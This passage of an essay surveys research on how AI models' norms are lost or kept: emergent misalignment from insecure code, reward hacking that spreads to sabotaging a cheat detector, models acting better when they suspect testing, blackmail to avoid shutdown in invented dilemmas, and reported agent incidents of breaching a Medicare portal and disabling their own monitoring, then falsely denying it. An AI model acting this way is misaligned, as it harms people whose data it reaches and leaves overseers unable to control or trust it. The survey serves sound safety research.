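Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, but they gave harmful advice to people who hadn't asked for it. Models fine-tuned to stop refusing complied with harmful requests but weren't malicious in general. So "don't help with crimes" and "don't harm the user" seem to be partly separate norms in a model, and further training can break either one without breaking the other.

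The bad conduct was broad but stronger in some contexts than others. GPT-4o gave more malicious answers when it had to format them as code. Some models behaved badly only in that format and seemed fine when they answered in ordinary prose. Similarly, when Betley and colleagues trained a model on number sequences generated by another model that had been instructed to be evil, its answers were worse the more closely a question resembled the training examples.

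In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects had the same effect as training on insecure code. So did reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is only a number, so it contains far less information than a written example. They infer from this that general malice must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

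When the researchers mixed right and wrong answers in the training data, broad misconduct appeared only once a quarter of the health advice or three-quarters of the code was bad. Most of the datasets in this research also consist of text written by other models. When Wang and colleagues used incorrect answers written by people, the misconduct appeared mainly in models that had also become slightly incoherent. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own imperfect records may therefore be at less risk than the headline rates suggest.

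### Learning to cheat

Many developers accidentally reward models for cheating, though few would deliberately train one on insecure code. A model that can't solve a programming task may make the automatic check report success anyway, which researchers call reward hacking. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, studies what else a model learns when its reward hacking succeeds.

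Researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on Anthropic's own tasks that were open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in ways the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked to help write a program for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

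Ordinary safety training, which used chat-like conversations, repaired only part of the damage. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked on tasks with tools, as one would expect if the norm was tied to the setting in which it was learned.

A more successful remedy was to add a sentence to the training prompts saying that the shortcuts were acceptable. Misconduct outside the training tasks was then 75 to 90 per cent lower. This resembles the experiment in which the user had asked for insecure code. Similarly, bluffing at poker doesn't make someone a liar, because everyone at the table has agreed to it. The remedy is limited, however, because the model still cheated on nearly every programming task.

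Wang and colleagues found a milder effect. Their model that had learned to cheat on real programming problems scored zero on their main test of broad malice, but it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Both companies found that cheating can spread to other kinds of dishonesty, but their results differ on how much further it goes. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell why.

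### Which character is the model playing?

The leading explanation is that bad examples change which character the model plays. Leibo and colleagues would describe this as changing the model's answer to "what kind of person am I?" *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises one version of this explanation, the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many people and fictional characters. Post-training selects one of them, the helpful Assistant, and refines it. Later examples then act as evidence about what the Assistant is like, and the model shifts towards the character that best explains them.

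Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, is a useful idealisation of this:

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{examples})}{P(\text{helpful} \mid \text{examples})} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{helpful})} \times \frac{P(\text{examples} \mid \text{malicious})}{P(\text{examples} \mid \text{helpful})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the Assistant is helpful rather than malicious. A helpful character would leave an unmentioned security hole in a piece of code one time in a hundred, and a malicious one half the time. Each such example multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so after two examples the odds are 2.5 to 1 in favour of malice. (Real training moves the weights in small steps and takes far more than two examples.) But if the user *asked* for insecure code, both characters would write it about equally often,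 and the odds would hardly change. The same reasoning explains why cheating didn't spread when the model had permission to cheat.

Wang and colleagues also found evidence inside the models, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that split a model's internal activity into 2.1 million separate features. Ten of these strongly controlled the misconduct. The most powerful responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made normal GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the chains of thought of some reasoning models that had been rewarded for bad advice.

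In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature could make a well-behaved model misbehave up to 62 per cent of the time. They searched a million web documents for the features' origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination. If the features do come from such stories, models learned the bad character from human culture too, and fine-tuning only strengthened it.

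These experiments are strong evidence that the features control behaviour, but weaker evidence that each feature is a character in any full sense, since several of Wang's ten concern sarcasm, satire or fiction in general. A single evil character also doesn't easily explain the variety of bad behaviour. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They found that models with almost the same overall rate of misconduct could misbehave in quite different ways, whereas a single character should presumably behave in much the same way whichever dataset brought it out.

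A defender can reply that there are several bad characters, and Wang and colleagues found that training on insecure code tended to produce a desire for control, while training on wrong advice produced more wrong advice. But if every pattern of misconduct can have its own character, the explanation becomes hard to test. Other researchers emphasize the intentions that the examples imply, or the training process. Domingues and colleagues point out that the explanations rest on different models and data, so nobody has properly tested them against one another.

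*Story Imprinting* fine-tuned a model only on third-person stories about human characters, which contain no direct evidence about the Assistant. The Assistant still picked up the characters' traits. For example, if friendly and helpful people in the stories talked about crows in certain circumstances, the Assistant did too. This suggests that the model treats the Assistant as another character of a familiar type, and that what it learns about similar characters also affects the Assistant.

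### Is the norm gone?

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then trained it on 120 examples of *secure* code. Its rate of malicious answers fell to 0.1 per cent. Training it on the same amount of correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent. 120 pieces of code could hardly teach a model decent conduct from scratch, so the norms were probably still in the weights. However, the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The health advice seems to have stopped the misconduct from spreading without fully undoing its cause.

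Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a reason to doubt such fast recoveries. They trained a model with 14 billion weights on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. At first, 40 good examples seemed to reverse the effect of the bad advice, and the second round of bad advice had almost no effect. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, the second round of bad advice worked, and most of the apparent quick recovery disappeared. They used only one model, so this doesn't refute the result with GPT-4o, but that experiment needs to be repeated, controlling for answer length.

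A low misconduct score after retraining may also be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after common remedies, a model can pass the standard tests but still misbehave when something in the context triggers it. The permission sentence might carry a similar risk if the model learns to associate bad conduct with prompts that resemble that sentence. Bad conduct may also be hard to prevent by changing the learning schedule. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different schedules and found none that clearly reduced the damage elsewhere without teaching the narrow task less well. They could partly predict which questions a model would answer badly from its internal activity before fine-tuning, so the damage depended on what the model had learned earlier as well as on the new examples.

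### Teaching the written rule

If norms are so easy to displace, developers might do better to teach them explicitly. In ordinary preference training, a company's policy determines which answers get high ratings, but the model is never given the policy and has to infer the rule from the ratings, like Heyes's child who learns the rule about bowing by watching who bows to whom. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches models the text of the rule and how to reason about it.

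OpenAI started with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, with no safety data. It put the relevant policy in the prompt and collected chains of thought that referred to it, along with the answers. It then kept the good examples, removed the policy from their prompts, and fine-tuned the model on them, so that the model had to recall the policy without seeing it. After that, it trained the model with reinforcement learning, using ratings from a second model that could read the policy.

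In one example, a user asked o1 how to hide payments from the police, encoding the request with the same rotation as in Zhao and colleagues' letter game. The model decoded the request, noted that the user was trying to trick it, went through the policy and refused. This is better than refusing anything scrambled, as Claude may have done with Golikov's competition problems. OpenAI reported that o1 was better than earlier models at refusing harmful requests and at accepting harmless ones that sounded bad.

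OpenAI also reported strong generalisation to safety problems unlike those in training, but most of its tests still took the familiar form of a user asking for something and the model deciding whether to provide it. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI taught models principles against acting covertly, then tested them in a wide range of unfamiliar tasks where a model could secretly break rules or withhold information. OpenAI's o3 did so in 13 per cent of cases before the training and 0.4 per cent after it. However, the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which itself made them behave better, so the improvement in real use could be smaller.

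OpenAI's 2024 announcement doesn't include a test of whether the norm survives later training for another purpose. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to the base model (the model as it was after pretraining). If what a model learned in pretraining can still affect its behaviour after later training, it may be worth changing the pretraining text itself.

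### Good examples in the pretraining text

Much of what people have written about AI describes it lying, scheming or taking over the world. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn from such text how an AI is supposed to behave. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion weights that differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, one on the same text with most discussion of AI removed, and two on ordinary text with about 1 per cent of synthetic documents added. The synthetic documents showed AI systems in difficult situations, behaving badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

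The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of dilemmas with two options. In one dilemma, it could design its successor to serve either its developers' goals or its own. The table shows the share of bad choices after pretraining.

| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
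| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The good examples often showed an AI considering the wrong choice and rejecting it. A model that has read almost nothing about such situations may not recognise what is at stake.

The model had come close to rehearsing the questions behind the 9 per cent, because the researchers had generated an average of about 2,800 good documents for each one. The 6 per cent is better evidence of transfer, because they wrote no documents for those questions. This evidence is still limited, since Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions and all of them had the same two-option format. Picking the better of two described actions is also much easier than behaving well in the middle of a long task.

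The effect lasted through several kinds of later training. All four models got the same post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on about two million conversations and then training on people's preferences. After this, when the prompt described the model as helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time and the model trained with ordinary text 34 per cent. Tice and colleagues then trained the models on another 1.9 million harmless conversations about Python and multiple-choice questions. Each model still behaved roughly as it had after post-training, although some earlier work had suggested that models drift back to what they learned in pretraining.

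(The model that had read extra examples of *bad* conduct did better after post-training than the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a clear representation of bad conduct may make it easier to train away.)

But when the researchers fine-tuned the four models on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, all of them became broadly malicious, and no kind of pretraining consistently protected them. The calculation with characters suggests why protecting models in advance might be hard. Even if good examples had made a malicious Assistant a million times less likely, four more pieces of insecure code would cancel that out. Real models don't follow the formula so exactly, but thousands of consistent examples can overcome a very strong expectation.

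The researchers also didn't use reinforcement learning with automatic checks, which most leading models now go through. Their results therefore don't show whether the effect of good examples in pretraining would last through a stage that rewards cheating.

### Reasons and examples

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared teaching conduct alone with teaching the reasons for it. The researchers worked at Anthropic, whose Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved very badly in invented dilemmas. In one, models with access to a company's email learned that an employee was having an affair and was about to shut them down, and some blackmailed him.

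An obvious remedy is to train the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant does the right thing, and Kutasov and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4. They then rewrote the examples so that the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning. Finally, they replaced the dilemmas with ordinary conversations in which a *user* faced a difficult choice and the assistant gave careful advice. The table gives average rates of misconduct on three tests, which were about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

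| Added training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The comparison between 15 and 3 per cent is the most direct evidence that reasons help, because both sets of examples showed the assistant behaving well in the same kind of situation. The advice conversations were much less like the tests, since the model had no tools and nobody was threatening to shut it down. Training on them still worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the tests. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct.

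Training a model on situations similar to the test can produce a good score without much general improvement. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like these, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those dilemmas. Testing only for blackmail would not have shown that the norm it learned failed to transfer.

The reasons themselves may not have made the difference. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, misconduct rose from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent. The unrevised advice came from a model already instructed to follow those values, and it presumably contained reasons too. So the quality of the reasoning, or something else about the revised answers, must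 matter a great deal, and bad reasons might teach little more than examples without reasons.

Good reasons would plausibly help by narrowing down the rules a model could learn from an example. An example of an assistant declining to blackmail someone fits many rules, including "don't mention affairs" and "do nothing when in doubt". An explanation that coercion is wrong, which Heyes would call commentary, rules out most of these and also applies to cases that don't involve an affair. Models in the letter game faced a similar ambiguity, with two rules that fitted every example, and learned the wrong one.

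Kutasov and colleagues also taught the constitution through documents resembling pretraining text, together with stories about AI systems that behave well. In a separate experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Many showed characters handling criticism calmly or setting boundaries in an ordinary conversation. The result fits the idea that models learn a character. So does the finding that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

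Models trained on these documents kept their improvement through reinforcement learning and stayed ahead of models that weren't. But the reinforcement learning was also meant to make models less harmful, so it was not a severe test of whether the improvement lasts. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating.

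### Do reasons make norms last?

The evidence that reasons help norms transfer is fairly good, though it isn't uniform and comes mostly from the companies that use these methods. When *ThinkSafe* (2026) removed the reasoning from examples of refusals, the effect depended on the model. A small model with 0.6 billion weights gave slightly fewer unsafe answers without the reasoning, with the average rate falling from 29.6 to 27.0 per cent. A model that small may be unable to make much use of an explanation.

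There is little evidence on whether reasons also protect a norm from later training. The pretraining documents in Tice's study often included reasons for the good choice, and their effect survived later training on harmless data but not on bad advice. The study had no matching set of documents without reasons, so we can't tell whether the reasons helped the effect last.

Teaching a model the reasons for a norm could make the norm easier to damage. If a model behaves well in many situations because of one general idea about its character, later training that changes the idea will affect its behavior in all of them. Separate habits would transfer less well, but losing one might leave the others intact. Researchers could test this by teaching the same conduct to two copies of a model, one with reasons and one without, giving both the same later training, and comparing how much of the conduct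 remains. The later training should include harmless work, tasks that reward cheating, and examples that contradict the norm, because a norm that survives one of these may not survive another.

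## Models in use: new mathematics, open-ended work and agent incidents

A model may do well on a test because the answers were in its training text, or behave well because it suspects that it is being tested. These doubts apply less to real use. A model can't have copied the solution to a problem that nobody had solved, and an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser) that breaks into a real database is not putting on good behaviour for a test. But real use lacks controlled comparisons, in which only one thing about a task changes, and the public hears mostly about the great successes and the alarming failures.

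### Problems with no answer to remember

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems, as reported in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

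In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Only 21 per cent of the results are counterexamples, which a model can sometimes find by searching. Most of the others prove something general. They point out that AI systems struggled with simple school word problems five years earlier.

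One of the manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns large networks in which every point must have one of a fixed set of colours, and each link has a rule that, given the colour at one end, allows exactly one colour at the other. The conjecture says that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some colouring satisfies almost all the rules from networks where no colouring satisfies more than a few. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a huge family of problems that most experts think have no efficient solution. It follows from the conjecture that, for many practical problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than the standard methods give is also NP-hard.

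The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes Moshkovitz's first reactions, including that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a few spot checks reveal errors. Specialists would have expected one of two other codes, and Moshkovitz still thought there might be a proof that used a third, more natural code.

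In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation on its quantum bits if it could consult a suitable table of ordinary yes-or-no answers. Most experts expected the answer to be no, but the model also proved this result, showing that the answer is yes. A system that only continued what experts write would have tended to answer no.

A proof of VP ≠ VNP, a statement that had been open since the late 1970s, appeared in November. The statement concerns the determinant and the permanent of a square of numbers. For a square of four numbers, with $a$ and $b$ above $c$ and $d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For larger squares, both combine the same products, about 2.4 quintillion of them for a square with 20 rows, but the determinant subtracts some of them, while the permanent adds them all. A shortcut computes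 the determinant in only a few thousand steps at that size. VP ≠ VNP implies that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because any method that uses addition and multiplication needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows.

Aaronson's later post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on 23 November. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". A proof like this has to cover every possible way of doing the calculation, including ways nobody has thought of, so trying examples would not have been enough.

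At least in mathematics, these results are very hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that models have only stored patterns. Blending old proofs would not normally produce a correct proof of something specialists had failed to prove for decades.

### Old tricks in new places

The model's most celebrated result in October concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis says that they are all on its centre line. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at each edge. The model excluded them from an eighth of the strip on both sides. (A proof of the full hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.)

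Leech and colleagues call the significance of this proof unprecedented, but they are not very impressed by its originality. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. OpenAI also says the result did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took much more than three hours of computation.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer makes a similar observation. Sauer has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric shape with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer found the trick, and two papers based on it, in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called both solutions deeply creative.

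So some of the new mathematics consists of familiar steps in unfamiliar combinations, which is what Liang and colleagues' model produced with strings of Greek letters. That model had only five operations to combine and was told which to use, whereas a mathematician has thousands and has to choose. Sauer also mentions a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and apply them again and again. Most mathematicians recombine other people's ideas, so doing the same doesn't show that a model can't really reason.

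### Practising against a reliable judge

Mathematics differs from most other work in that a computer can check it. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, rejects any proof in which a step doesn't follow from earlier steps by fixed rules. By Leech and colleagues' count, 42 per cent of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. This is easy for the zeta function, because the statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition.

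A checker like this could help during training, when a model can attempt a huge number of problems and get a reward only for valid proofs. Flattery can't earn a reward from Lean, though it could from the human raters in Sharma's study, who liked to be agreed with. After training, a developer can use the checker to discard the failed attempts and publish the rest.

Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, argues on these grounds that the October results could be a step towards general intelligence or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "with no generality whatsoever". OpenAI has not explained how it trained the model, so outsiders can't rule out the second possibility. But his objection is about how far the ability extends beyond mathematics. A method that proves the Unique Games Conjecture and also settles questions about primes and quantum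 computers is already quite general within mathematics.

Anyone who had seen the young market sellers in India only at their stalls would have badly overestimated their school arithmetic. Research mathematics may similarly be a familiar setting for these models, and judging them by it could lead us to overestimate their reasoning elsewhere. A famous open problem has new content, but it is stated precisely and has a clear standard for success, like the problems a model would have practised on.

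The successes are also a minority of the attempts. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9 per cent, and counting only full solutions gives about 6 per cent. This doesn't mean that the model is fragile, because these were open problems and no human could have solved 6 per cent of them. (Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45 per cent, so the rate probably depends a lot on which problems one includes.)

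It would be more useful to know what the model wrote about the other 3,600 or so. If it reported that it had found no proof, it followed the norm of admitting failure. If it wrote thousands of confident but invalid proofs and OpenAI filtered them out, it has the mathematical skill but doesn't follow the norm. There isn't enough published evidence to tell which happened, because OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. OpenAI was still more open than in the summer, when it announced ten solved problems without saying how many others it had tried (Willison, 2026).

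A day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of one sign error. According to Retraction Watch, the error invalidated an argument in the first manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Lean would have rejected the step with the wrong sign. Leech and colleagues report that another 14 papers needed repairs, which they consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

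Tests in which outsiders choose the problems in advance measure mathematical ability more fairly than examples a company selects itself, because the organisers see the failures as well as the successes. First Proof, a project run by a group of leading mathematicians, tests models this way on research-level problems. Its second round, in 2026, had stricter rules than the first, and only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to take part. Scientific American reported mixed results and described the models as useful but deeply flawed assistants. The autumn's results have since made that assessment of the models' abilities out of date.

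### Correct proofs that are hard to follow

A proof can be valid and still break the norms of good mathematical writing. Moshkovitz found the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without help from an AI. The paper mentioned earlier work without explaining why that work applied, even though known results seemed to rule that out, and its citations were often irrelevant. When Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model what a central part of the proof established, Astra had to piece the answer together from claims scattered throughout the paper.

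We would expect this from a reward that depends only on whether a proof is valid. Qwen stopped writing explanatory remarks under a similar reward in Gandhi and colleagues' number game. Lean can check a proof without an explanation of why the approach should work, so training against it would not reward a model for giving one.

Crediting other people's work is another norm that a proof checker doesn't test for. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports complaints that the ten results from the summer fell short of academic standards. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. OpenAI is also responsible for any failings, because it decides what to publish under its name. In October it promised better citations and explanations in future releases.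 If it can get these by asking the model to rewrite its papers, the model had already learned the norms but wasn't following them.

### Work without a reliable judge

An answer that can be checked doesn't necessarily contain a new idea. An elliptic curve is an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 - 2$, which has the solution $x = 3$, $y = 5$. Drawing the tangent at that point leads to another solution, with $x = 129/100$, and repeating steps like this produces all the other solutions in fractions. Because one starting solution is enough, this curve has rank 1. Curves of high rank need many independent starting solutions and are very hard to find, but a computer can quickly confirm that a given set of solutions is independent.

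According to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Whether ranks have any limit is still unknown, and the searches didn't supply the new idea that answering this question seems to need. The same models did find new constructions for other problems, so this one case mainly shows that their success is uneven even in areas of mathematics where results are easy to check.

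Automatic tests can only partly check software, because a program can pass them all and still be a bad contribution. It might duplicate existing code, for example, or change ten files where one would do. FrontierCode 2.0, launched by the coding company Cognition in October 2026, therefore grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer, who decides what goes into it, would accept them. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1 per cent, the best result in its comparison.

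That leaves a lot of room for improvement, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how human programmers would score. Maintainers reject plenty of work from people, especially newcomers who don't know a project's customs. Many of those customs are norms in Heyes's sense, which people learn by seeing what maintainers accept, reject and complain about. A model that writes correct code but ignores them would have the skill without the norms, like the author of an unreadable proof. We can't tell from a single overall score how many failures are of this kind and how many are ordinary bugs.

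In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. We would expect this gap if models improve fastest on tasks where their answers can be checked automatically during training. Results from controlled tests also fit this explanation, since reinforcement learning with automatic checks made Tülu 3 less likely to respond that a question had no answer.

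The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks is hard to measure, however. Models fully solved about 6 per cent of the mathematics problems and scored 49.1 per cent on code, but the mathematics problems were much harder, so these figures don't show that models are better at pleasing maintainers than at mathematics. A fair comparison needs checkable and open-ended tasks that people find about equally difficult. It also needs a good way to score the open-ended tasks, which they lack by definition. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from disagreement among judges.

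The boundary between what a computer can check and what needs expert judgement also moves. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warned that the correctness of research-level proofs was hard to establish without expert review. By November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* was reporting that AI was changing mathematics through its ability to "autoformalize" proofs, or translate them into a form that a computer can check. Some of the checking that had needed experts could now be done by computer once a proof was translated. The same may happen in other fields where people agree on what counts as correct. It is much harder to imagine for moral norms, because a formal checker for fairness would first need an agreed definition of fairness.

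### Agents that break rules

Evidence about moral norms from real use consists mostly of incidents. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government heard about it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

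On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's own safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agent pushed too hard to finish its task, but also said it had no satisfying explanation. Over-persistence could explain why an agent removes an obstacle, but it explains the false denial less naturally.

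A single case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. These agents were doing real work, so the incidents also show that misconduct isn't limited to the contrived dilemmas that researchers write. They don't show how often it happens, because the share of cases that OpenAI noticed and published is unknown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its agents carried out ten million tasks in the period. If the 19 published cases were one in ten of the total, there were 190 cases, or about one in every 53,000 tasks. If they were one in a thousand, there were 19,000 cases, or about one in every 530 tasks.

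The cluster of incidents in May and June could mean that the models of that time were worse, that more people were using agents, or that somebody checked the records for those months more carefully. The count also can't be used to compare companies, because a company that published nothing would appear to have no incidents. New York's parking tickets could be used to compare countries because all the diplomats faced the same conditions. To learn as much about agents, we would need the number of tasks, an estimate of how many incidents went unnoticed, and a comparison with another model or with human contractors who had the same access.

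Incident reports also leave the kind of fragility unclear. An agent that breaks into a portal might never have learned that a login page means "keep out". It might respect the rule in conversation but fail to apply it when working with tools, like the Anthropic model that, after safety training, behaved well only in chat. Or it might respect the rule except when breaking it would help finish a task. The first problem calls for teaching the norm, the second for more varied practice, and the third for making the norm hold under pressure, or for supervision that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

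Developers could find out which it was by rerunning the task in a safe copy of its environment. In one version the agent could reach its goal without the portal, and in another the instructions would state plainly that the portal was off limits. If the agent stayed out when it had an easier route but broke in when it didn't, even when plainly told not to, it would be giving way under pressure rather than misunderstanding the rule.
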